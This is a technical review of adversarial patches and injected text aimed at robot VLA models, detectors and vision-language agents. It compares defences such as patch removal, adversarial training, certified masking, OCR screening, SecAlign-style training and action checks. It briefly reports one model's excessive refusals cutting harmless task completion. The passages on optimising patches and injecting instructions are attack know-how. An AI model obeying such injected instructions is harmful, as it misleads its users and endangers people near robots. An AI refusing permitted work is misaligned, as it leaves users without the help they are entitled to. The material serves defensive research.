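The physical trials used a printed patch placed in view of a webcam watching a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and moving objects, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. The main text gives no failure rate for the arm without the patch, and in simulation the robot often failed without one, so some of the 43% may be mistakes the arm would have made anyway.

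### Transfer to different robot models

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested transfer between less similar models. They computed patches on FastWAM, a *world action model*, which also learns to predict how a scene will change. One version of their objective maximises

D = ‖h_patch − h_clean‖ / ‖h_clean‖

Here h_clean is the list of numbers inside the model just before it outputs a movement, and h_patch is the same list when the patch is in view. The objective doesn't specify a wrong movement, so the program can optimise one patch over tasks that require different movements.

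The robot had a fixed camera and another on its wrist. For each camera, the program calculated where the corners of a 25-centimetre patch would appear and removed the parts hidden behind objects. It also varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. In the tests, the patch lay on the table beneath an object the robot had to handle. The results table gives the share of tasks the robot completed, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

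| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Computed patch under the object | Computed patch in the centre of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to compute the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 77.8% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 80.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 76.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 75.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 50.0% |

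The patch transferred to all four other models. The results with a random patch show that adding a colourful square explains only part of the effect. Position was just as important. Against FastWAM, a random patch under the object did more damage than the computed patch in the centre of the table.

This success is consistent with the failure of jailbreak images to transfer between VLMs. Liu and colleagues' attack only had to make the robot fail in some way, while a jailbreak has to make the model produce a particular kind of answer.

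In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the same patch under the second object. The robot completed only 3.3% of the tasks, but in 87% of the failures it had handled the first object correctly. They conclude that an attacker can move the patch to choose which object the robot mishandles. However, a general disturbance that builds up over time would also tend to spoil the later step, so the evidence would be stronger with a count of which steps failed when the patch was under the first object. The main text reports that printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but gives no success rate.

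Other studies test attacks that require less knowledge. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) compared patches computed with four levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker used only the general model from which the robot's model was made. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed patch from only the first part of the robot's movement. They report that it greatly reduced task success in simulation and on a real robot.

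Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed patches using only the movements that a model predicted. Their program makes random changes to a natural-looking picture from an image generator, checks which changes bring the predicted movement closer to the one the attacker chose, and adjusts the picture accordingly. In simulation, the average success rate against OpenVLA was 86.0% for patches based on simulated data and 79.3% for patches based on real-world data.

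An ordinary picture in the same place scored 39.5%, compared with 23.5% without a picture. The measure evidently counts ordinary task failures as successful attacks, so the 86.0% overstates the effect of the optimisation. Han and colleagues also report that printed patches placed in front of a real Franka robot arm repeatably caused targeted behaviour.

### What signs and patches need from the camera

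Readable signs and computed patches differ in what has to survive the camera.

| | Readable sign | Computed patch against a VLA model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, or none for a simple sign | Weights of the target or a substitute, or many queries |
| What the camera must preserve | Enough of the letters to read them | Enough of the colours and shapes to shift the output |
| Preparation for changing views | Tests on pictures from several positions | EOT, sometimes with a 3D model of the scene |
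| Digital result | 81.8% wrong commands (DriveLM with GPT-4o) | Up to 100% failed tasks (OpenVLA) |
| Physical result | 87.8–92.5% wrong commands (GPT-4o, small car) | Just over 43% success in 100 trials (UR10e arm) |

The signs showed no loss of success after printing, while the patches' success fell by more than half. The tasks and models differ, so the table doesn't measure the digital-to-physical gap for either method, but it is plausible that printing weakens patches more than signs. A printer that dulls a bright red hardly affects a word, but it can weaken a pattern whose colours an optimiser chose for their effect on one model.

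A sign is still harder to read from farther away. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, letters 20 centimetres high span 20 pixels at 10 metres and about 7 at 30 metres. At 30 metres, a stroke one-sixth as wide as the letter's height is only about one pixel wide. Bad weather may also make a sign harder to read. When Burbano and colleagues added simulated rain, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 91% to 80% on CloudTrack but hardly changed for drone landing.

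Computed patches against robots still need most of the older techniques, including gradients or an estimate of them, a mask and EOT. Printable colours and smooth patterns would probably help too. Wang and colleagues (2024) and Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised for neither, which may be one reason the patch on the UR10e arm worked less well than in simulation.

Burbano and colleagues also tried computed patches on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture produced the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one covering 64% did so 40% of the time. They tested the patches on LLaVA, with full access to its weights, so the results are not directly comparable with the signs' success on GPT-4o and InternVL. Still, they suggest that readable words are an easier way than computed patches to control a planner that answers in text.

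### Tests on deployed machines

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) records where researchers tested each attack. It lists PINA, an attack on navigation agents, as tested only in simulation. TRAP, which uses a patch to hijack the written reasoning that some VLA models produce before moving, was also tested physically. Physical tests can still be far from everyday use, as they were with the robotic car and the laboratory arms.

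None of the studies described here reports a successful attack on a commercial car, delivery drone or robot in normal service. The experiments with signs don't show whether a separate obstacle sensor or emergency brake would override the model's command. Experiments on robot arms usually measure failed tasks, and a failure could be a dropped cup or an arm that never moves. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements that they considered dangerous to people nearby, but they did not measure how often the arm would have hit someone.

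## Defences that protect the vision model

Some defences find the patch and cover it before the picture reaches the model. Others train the model on attacked pictures, or compare its answers on many partly covered copies of the same picture. All of them are meant to keep the model's output correct. They don't filter injected instructions or limit what an agent can do after a wrong output.

### Finding and removing the patch

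In a detection-and-removal defence, a separate program called the locator marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The defence then covers or repaints those pixels and passes the picture to the vision model, which needs no changes. The locator needs some signal that distinguishes a patch from the rest of the scene.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine of these defences on pictures of people. The paper's supplement describes how each defence finds a patch.

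| Defence | What it treats as a sign of a patch |
|---|---|
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels |
| Jedi | High entropy, meaning an unpredictable mix of pixel values |
| Zmask | Unusually large values in the network's internal features |
| SAC | Pixels that a trained segmentation network labels as patch |
| Adyolo | Objects that a YOLO detector puts in an extra "patch" class |
| NAPGuard | Objects found by a separate detector trained on patches, including natural-looking ones |
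| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings in meaning and appearance, outlined by SAM, a general segmentation model |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained to redraw clean pictures redraws badly |
| DIFFender | Areas picked out by an image generator that follows text prompts |

Entropy, for example, has a simple formula:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness i. A window of blue sky with a single brightness has an entropy of 0. If 64 brightness values are equally common, the entropy is 6. A garish patch has high entropy, but leaves or a printed page may too, so a locator that relies on entropy can cover harmless parts of the scene.

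After the locator marks the pixels, most defences fill them with black or grey. Jedi instead repaints them from the edge inwards using nearby colours, and DIFFender repaints them with its image generator. Zheng and colleagues found that black worked better than grey and that repainting had mixed results. The filling mattered much less than the quality of the defence.

An attacker who knows the locator can optimise the patch to fool it as well as the detector:

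L = L_hide + λ L_locate

L_hide is the detector's confidence that a person is there, L_locate is how strongly the locator marks the patch, and λ sets the balance between them. If the locator is a neural network with usable gradients, the attacker can minimise both terms with the same method as before. Zheng and colleagues attacked Adyolo and NAPGuard this way.

Other clues are easy to avoid without gradients from the locator. For example, a smoother patch can get past LGS, and most attackers already use a smoothness penalty for other reasons.

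A patch is harder to hide when the defence looks for something the attack depends on. Jedi and Zmask held up better because Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask for unusually large feature values, and reducing either one also weakens the patch. DIFFender makes random choices, which make it harder for an attacker to optimise a patch against it.

PAD also stayed largely effective, but the evidence for its strength is weaker. The researchers couldn't get a usable gradient from SAM, so they could only attack PAD indirectly, by making the patch blend in with its surroundings. A better attack might still succeed where this one failed.

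### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training doesn't try to find the patch. It trains the model on pictures altered to fool it:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈B} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that, for each picture x with correct answer y, searches a set B of allowed changes for the δ that most increases the error L. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the error on the altered pictures. This defence has no separate locator for an attacker to fool, and the model has already been trained against attacks that used its own gradients.

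A model trained this way learns to resist the changes in B but may not resist others. Most researchers have limited B to faint changes across the whole image, such as at most 4/255 per pixel value. A patch is far outside that set, so a model may learn to ignore faint patterns and still respond strongly to a bright square. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, such training gave classifiers only partial protection against patches.

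Training a detector on patches instead takes a lot of computation. Existing methods for classifiers search each picture for the most damaging patch position, and with several people in a picture, the search must be repeated for each person. According to the appendix of *PBCAT* (2025), one such method needs n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network per training step, where n is the number of objects, k the number of attack steps and t the number of positions tried. With five objects, 20 steps and four positions, that is 500 passes.

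Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, presented a cheaper method at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. It combines small patches with a faint change to the whole picture:

1. The program picks a random square inside the box around an object. A patch in a fixed position would reveal to the detector where the box is. Each object has only a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also learns from unpatched objects.
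2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where the detector is most sensitive.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255 and adds a change of up to 4/255 to the whole picture.
4. It uses one gradient calculation to update both the model's weights and the attack, then repeats the cycle.

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on person detection against three attacks: AdvPatch, the printed card by Thys and colleagues; AdvTexture, the repeating clothing pattern by Hu and colleagues; and AdvCaT, which makes clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage. They tested the clothing on 3D figures rendered into photographs of 130 scenes. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) in detecting people.

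| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 81.1% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Feature clipping (Yu and colleagues) | 96.8% | 53.0% | 81.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint whole-image changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
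| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT was the strongest defence against all three attacks, and it lowered AP on clean photographs by less than a point. But when the person wore adversarial clothing, AP with PBCAT was still more than 30 points below the clean level. Removal defences barely helped against the clothing, perhaps because covering a whole outfit also covers most of the person.

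Training on faint changes helped against patches more than the mismatch between the two would suggest. Against AdvPatch, it beat eight of the ten removal, filtering and similar defences in the study. But the benefit depended on the detector. On FCOS, AP under AdvPatch was 53.9% with ordinary training and 29.9% after training on faint changes. With PBCAT it was 58.0%, just four points above ordinary training.

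When Faster R-CNN was trained with only square patches, its AP under AdvPatch was 35.4%, slightly below that of the undefended detector. Adding the faint whole-image change raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. Using larger patches also failed, and Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much information about the object for the detector to learn from the picture.

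PBCAT adds no computation when the detector is in use. Training Faster R-CNN with it took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes to images. The method starts from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. No such networks were available for YOLO detectors, the family that most person-hiding studies attack, so the researchers left them out.

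### Proving that no patch can change the answer

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. A certified defence instead proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proposes one that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the picture with masks and compares the resulting labels.

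Take a picture of 6 × 6 pixels and a patch of 2 × 2. The defence uses masks of 3 × 3 pixels, which cover rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 and columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6. This gives nine masks, and wherever the patch is, at least one of them covers it completely. In general, if the masks are at most s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks need a width of

m = p + s − 1

which is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 here.

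Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch in the top right corner makes the classifier label it as a cat. Only the top right mask covers the whole patch.

1. The defence applies each mask on its own and records the nine labels. The top right mask gives "dog". The other eight leave some of the patch visible, so the attacker may control those labels. Suppose seven are "cat" and one is "fox".
2. If all nine labels agreed, the defence would return that label. They don't, so it checks each minority label in a second round.
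3. To check "fox", it keeps the mask that produced this label and adds each of the nine masks in turn. When it adds the top right mask, the patch disappears and the label becomes "dog". The labels disagree, so the defence rejects "fox".
4. To check "dog", it keeps the top right mask and again adds each mask in turn. The patch is already covered, so all nine labels are "dog" and the defence returns "dog".
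5. If no minority label had passed, the defence would have returned the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for all i and j

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are masks, which may be the same one, and y is the correct label. If this holds, the defence can't return a wrong label for any patch of the stated size:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one.
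- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because adding the mask that covers the patch gives the right label and breaks the agreement.
- If a wrong label has the majority, the right label is in the minority. It passes the second round, so the defence returns it before it would fall back on the majority.

The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence. The argument also applies to both readable words and computed pixel patterns, as long as they fit under one mask.

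With k masks, there are k(k + 1)/2 combinations to check, or 45 in this example. The standard version of PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, which gives 666 combinations. *Certified accuracy* is the share of labelled test pictures that pass the whole check. The table gives results on ImageNet for a vision transformer that had an accuracy of 84.8% without the defence.

| Patch, as a share of the picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
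|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 × 64 pixels) | – | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | Over 80% | 20.5% |

PatchGuard, the best earlier method in the comparison, had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a 2% patch. It used networks with small receptive fields, which limit how many local features a patch can affect but also how much of the picture each feature can use. PatchCleanser avoids this second limit because it changes only the picture, not the network. On ImageNette, an easier dataset, it certified 96.4% of pictures against a 2% patch.

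The main drawback is that the defence is slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per picture, while a camera recording 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell to 44.3%.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker uses a larger patch, or more patches, than the defender assumed. When the defence allowed for two patches each covering 1% of the picture, instead of one covering 2%, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures fell from 63.2% to 45.8%.

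### Certification results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser. The method needs only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that six of them cover each possible patch position. If the labels for the masked images disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times.

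The paper's main theorems do not fully support this result. They prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. For example, an attacker might make a wrong label appear exactly six times too. The reported certified accuracy for a 3% patch is also highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask covers the patch, which is odd because the attacker may then control every label but one.

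PatchCleanser's score also depends on what the pictures show. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of pictures. Speed limit signs differ from one another only in their digits, and a mask over the centre can hide those digits. With the smaller classifier, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit pictures.

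Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, most often near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. The table compares both kinds of training for ResNet-50, the better of the two classifiers.

| | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
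| Attacked pictures, without the defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Attacked pictures, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack, because the classifier made too many mistakes on masked signs. The patches in these tests targeted the undefended classifier, so patches designed to defeat the defence could lower the 85.7% figure. The certified 60.0% holds for any patch of the stated size. The study used 2,000 test pictures and trained each model once.

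A certificate from a test set also doesn't show whether a particular new picture is safe. The standard check starts from a clean picture with a known label, but a deployed system has neither. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why replacing the known label with the model's own prediction doesn't solve the problem. If a patch has changed the prediction, the mask that covers the patch changes it back. The predictions then disagree, so the check fails even if PatchCleanser has recovered the right label.

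MRCert uses up to four masks at once to work out whether a picture contains a patch, and can then certify the label it returns. Its certified accuracy was 35.1% on ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, which covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 picture. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these pictures. Checking every combination of up to four masks would be slow, because 36 masks give 82,251 combinations, compared with 666 for up to two masks.

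If a patch is too large for a defence to guarantee that the model's first choice of label is right, the defence may still guarantee that the right label is among the model's top several choices. For one photograph of a marmot with a patch 80 pixels wide, the method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) guaranteed that the right label would stay in the top 11. Two competing methods could guarantee only the top 1,000, which included every label because there were 1,000 categories.

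### Detectors and models that write text

PatchCleanser compares single labels, but a detector returns a list of boxes. Each mask can shift the boxes slightly, so the defence needs a rule for deciding when two boxes show the same object. A mask can also completely hide a small or distant person, in which case the detector is right to report no one. Keeping every object found in at least one masked picture would help against hiding attacks, but it would also let an attacker add a false object by fooling the detector on just one of those pictures.

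Certified defences for detectors exist, but they rely on strict assumptions. Zheng and colleagues tested two, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker needs limits on the number and size of patches, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches because it checks every possible position. Against one patch on YOLOv3, the two defences achieved an AP of 68.5% and 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. These are ordinary AP scores against one known attack, not certified scores. They show how much accuracy is given up for the proof, but an attack designed to fool NutNet could reverse the order.

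Free text from a vision-language model (VLM) is harder still. "A dog on a sofa" and "a brown dog lying on a couch" are both correct, but an exact comparison would wrongly report a disagreement. A second language model could check whether the answers mean the same thing, but then the proof would also have to cover that model's errors. A mask may also hide the detail the user asked about. Running the full check with 36 masks would require generating 666 answers, each with many tokens.

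The method should still work if the VLM must choose from a short list, such as "land" or "do not land", because the model then acts as a classifier. The proof would require the model to choose correctly under every pair of masks and the patch to fit under one mask. This type of proof doesn't cover faint changes to the whole picture.

### How the ICCV re-evaluation changed the rankings

Earlier studies of patch defences used different attacks, patch positions and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues, also at ICCV 2025, tested 11 defences under common conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted each one into 1,000 pictures. The table covers digital tests of the nine uncertified defences. It gives the AP for detecting people under hiding attacks that weren't designed to fool the defences. The worst case is the lowest AP for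 any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Average under attack | Worst case | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | 92.7% |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% |
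| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform about equally well on average, but NutNet does much better in its worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

Some earlier studies ranked defences by how accurately they located the patch. By that measure, NAPGuard came first by a wide margin and NutNet was only average. SAC and PAD show why the two rankings differ. Against one version of AdvTexture, SAC's masks had an overlap of 31.8% with the patches, compared with 21.4% for PAD, but AP recovered to only 58.8% with SAC, compared with 72.8% with PAD. SAC tends to draw small masks, while PAD often covers some of the background. A plausible explanation is that covering extra background does little harm, while leaving part of a patch visible can keep the attack working.

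Adaptive attacks changed the ranking of the defences again. They easily bypassed SAC, and NutNet, the best defence in the ordinary tests, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, the worst. NAPGuard's large lead over Jedi also disappeared in a rough comparison with results from Li and colleagues, whose study used different pictures and patches. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard averaged 85.8% AP in the ordinary tests and Jedi 68.1%. Against an AdvPatch attack with full knowledge of the defence, Li and colleagues measured 47.0% for NAPGuard and 64.4% for Jedi.

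Most defences did little against natural-looking patches. With one dog-shaped patch, AP was 73.5% without a defence, and NAPGuard raised it by only 7.8 points, to 81.3%. But this patch was weak to begin with, and the final AP was slightly higher than the 79.2% NAPGuard reached against T-SEA, a much stronger patch that had lowered AP to 36.6%.

Unfamiliar patches were a more serious problem for locators that learn from examples. SAC's AP was 4.2% against AdvCloak, a patch missing from its training data. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, still without AdvCloak, and its AP rose to 71.3%. Adyolo improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%, so more varied training data doesn't help every locator equally.

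In a smaller test of appearing attacks on six detectors, PAD and NutNet removed every false detection of a person. Adyolo made the attack slightly more effective on five of the six because it classified the patch itself as a person.

### Tests with printed patches

Researchers have tested few of these defences outside digital images. The PatchCleanser results come from digital test sets, and Saxena and colleagues leave physical stickers to future work. PatchCleanser's proof also applies to printed patches, because it covers any content inside the patch. But the guarantee holds only if the classifier labels the actual photograph correctly under every pair of masks, and glare, blur or a shadow elsewhere on the sign could prevent this.

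Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on four indoor and outdoor videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. They report that the ordinary detector often missed the wearers and that the PBCAT detector found them in most frames, but they give no detection rates. The creators of the two attacks supplied the videos. The clothing predates PBCAT, so it was not designed to fool this defence.

A camera may weaken a defence as well as an attack. Li and colleagues overlook this when they argue that digital tests are enough because printing and changing light usually weaken an attack. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from angles spanning 180°. Defences that had done well in the digital tests generally did well here too, but several overtook PAD. PAD still found and removed the patches, but it often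 mistook people for patches and covered them as well.

The defences worked better in brighter light. They were weakest when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

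## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

An instruction in plain black letters looks like any other sign, so a program that removes patches won't remove it. Covering all writing would stop the attack, but an agent that can't read road signs or web pages is of little use. A text filter can search the words in a picture for instructions, but computed adversarial patterns usually contain no words.

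A developer therefore needs separate filters for the two attacks, but limits on the agent's actions work the same way whether a sign, a patch or an email misled the model.

### Screening text in pictures

Before the model answers, the agent's software can extract any text from a picture with optical character recognition (OCR). *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other simple defences on three commercial models, each of which answered questions about 100 document pictures. The researchers had added readable text to each picture to make the model call a software tool that the user hadn't asked for. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made exactly that call.

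| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to use only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
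| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Marking all the text as untrusted worked better than removing the suspicious parts, probably in part because the filter cleaned only the extracted text and the model still received the original picture. Sending only the extracted text would fix this and keep pixels computed by an attacker away from the main model, but the agent would lose photographs, charts and page layouts.

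The researchers designed the attacks for undefended models, so an attacker who knew about a defence would probably do better. They also didn't measure how many questions the models still answered correctly with each defence in place.

Defensive prompts only partly protected models against instructions written on objects in simulated rooms and streets. Li and Chen told the models to ignore instructions in the picture, which lowered the attack's success rate from 63–65% to 43–49%. A more specialised prompt lowered it to 41–43%. They also asked a model to output a code word whenever a picture contained an instruction. The model missed every injected instruction and gave a false alarm on 13.9% of clean pictures. The check relied on the model under attack, so the injected instruction could override the check as well as the user's question.

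*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes a filter inside the model against attacks that use computed pixels. The paper finds that these attacks depend on a small number of image tokens. The filter uses gradients to find the tokens with the most influence on the model's internal features, then masks them. This requires one forward pass, one backward pass and access to the model's weights. The paper reports that the defence greatly reduces attack success while preserving performance on ordinary tasks, but it leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

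### Training models to ignore instructions in data

A developer can also train the model to ignore instructions in the material it processes. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes one such method, SecAlign. Special markers separate the user's request from untrusted data, and a filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake them. The developer then trains the model on texts with injected instructions, each paired with a preferred reply that carries out the user's request and a rejected reply that carries out the injected instruction.

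SecAlign and its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), train the model by minimising

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log [π(y₊ | x′) / π₀(y₊ | x′)] − β log [π(y₋ | x′) / π₀(y₋ | x′)]

Here x′ is the input with the injected instruction, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns m into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely π stays to π₀. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

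In early tests, attacks on SecAlign almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks later broke many proposed defences, including Meta-SecAlign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attribute part of this to the training formula, which keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, where the original is insecure. They replace π₀(y | x′) with π₀(y | x), where x′ is the attacked input and x is the same input without the injection, because an ideal model would answer x′ as the original model answers x. Developers make x′ by adding an instruction to x, so they already have x.

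The new formula also gives more weight to examples that mislead the original model. An example's influence on training is proportional to its weight, σ(−m). At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so the old formula gives m = 0 and a weight of 0.5 for every example. If an injection raises the log odds of the rejected reply by 20 and β = 0.1, the new formula gives m = −2 and a weight of about 0.88.

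Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, a program tried 240 versions of the injected instruction and kept the most effective one. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, which they trained on attacks found with a smaller model.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a tool-using agent, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
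| Fixed attacks in 12 kinds of agent task | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Readable text in images, up to 1,600 attempts | 80–100% | 77–100% | 0% |
| Document questions answered correctly, no attack | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Agent tasks completed, no attack | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

The image result is surprising because the training used only text. Two of the researchers had also helped design the image attack, so an independent test would be valuable. The researchers didn't test computed images, and the protection may not extend to those.

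The method also requires the software to label which inputs are untrusted. This is easy for a downloaded document but harder for a screenshot that shows the user's notes beside a stranger's web page. A robot's camera image may contain both a malicious sign and a safety notice that the robot should obey. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that getting a model to follow instructions in data only when they fit the user's request is still an open problem.

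### Figures from the laboratories

AI laboratories publish some results on prompt injection, but attackers' success rates depend heavily on how many attempts they get. The figures most relevant to computer use come from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by SuperAlign, a secondary source.

| Agent | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use through the screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
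| Computer use through the screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Coding with terminal tools | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Coding with terminal tools | 200 | On | 0% |

The same model was therefore far more vulnerable when it worked through a screen than in a restricted coding environment.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 reports better results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be about 2.3%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0%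 against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

Some of the injected text probably reached Opus 4.6 through screenshots, but none of these figures gives a separate rate for images. They also can't show how well either model resists a computed patch.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against the older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some cases evidently resist repeated attempts much better than others.

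Anthropic also tested its safeguards for Opus 4.5 in a browser. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but these rates are shares of all attacks, not the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeded, so they are not comparable with the 63%.

Other laboratories have disclosed less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 doesn't break down success rates by type of agent or number of attempts, while Google's card for Gemini 3 gives only relative improvements.

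Resistance to attacks can also make an agent less useful. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of one set of harmless agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Checking and limiting actions

An *action check* compares each proposed action with the user's request before the software carries it out. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, the check can block an attempt to send an email. This could stop attacks that use either readable instructions or computed patches, as long as the resulting action doesn't fit the task.

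The checker is safer if it doesn't see the picture that misled the main model, as Wu and colleagues showed in experiments with web agents. But without the screenshot, the checker may be unable to determine whether a click at certain coordinates opens a menu or makes a payment. The software can supply the button's label from the page's code, although an attacker who controls the page may control that label too.

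Asking an agent to review its own actions is a weaker version of this defence. In GhostEI-Bench, the test of phone agents, Chen, Song and colleagues found that self-review lowered GPT-5-chat-latest's vulnerability rate from 41.7% to 34.6%, but ordinary failures rose from 26 to 32 of the 110 cases. Longer reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's vulnerability rate unchanged at 40.0% and cut its task completion from 50.0% to 40.9%.

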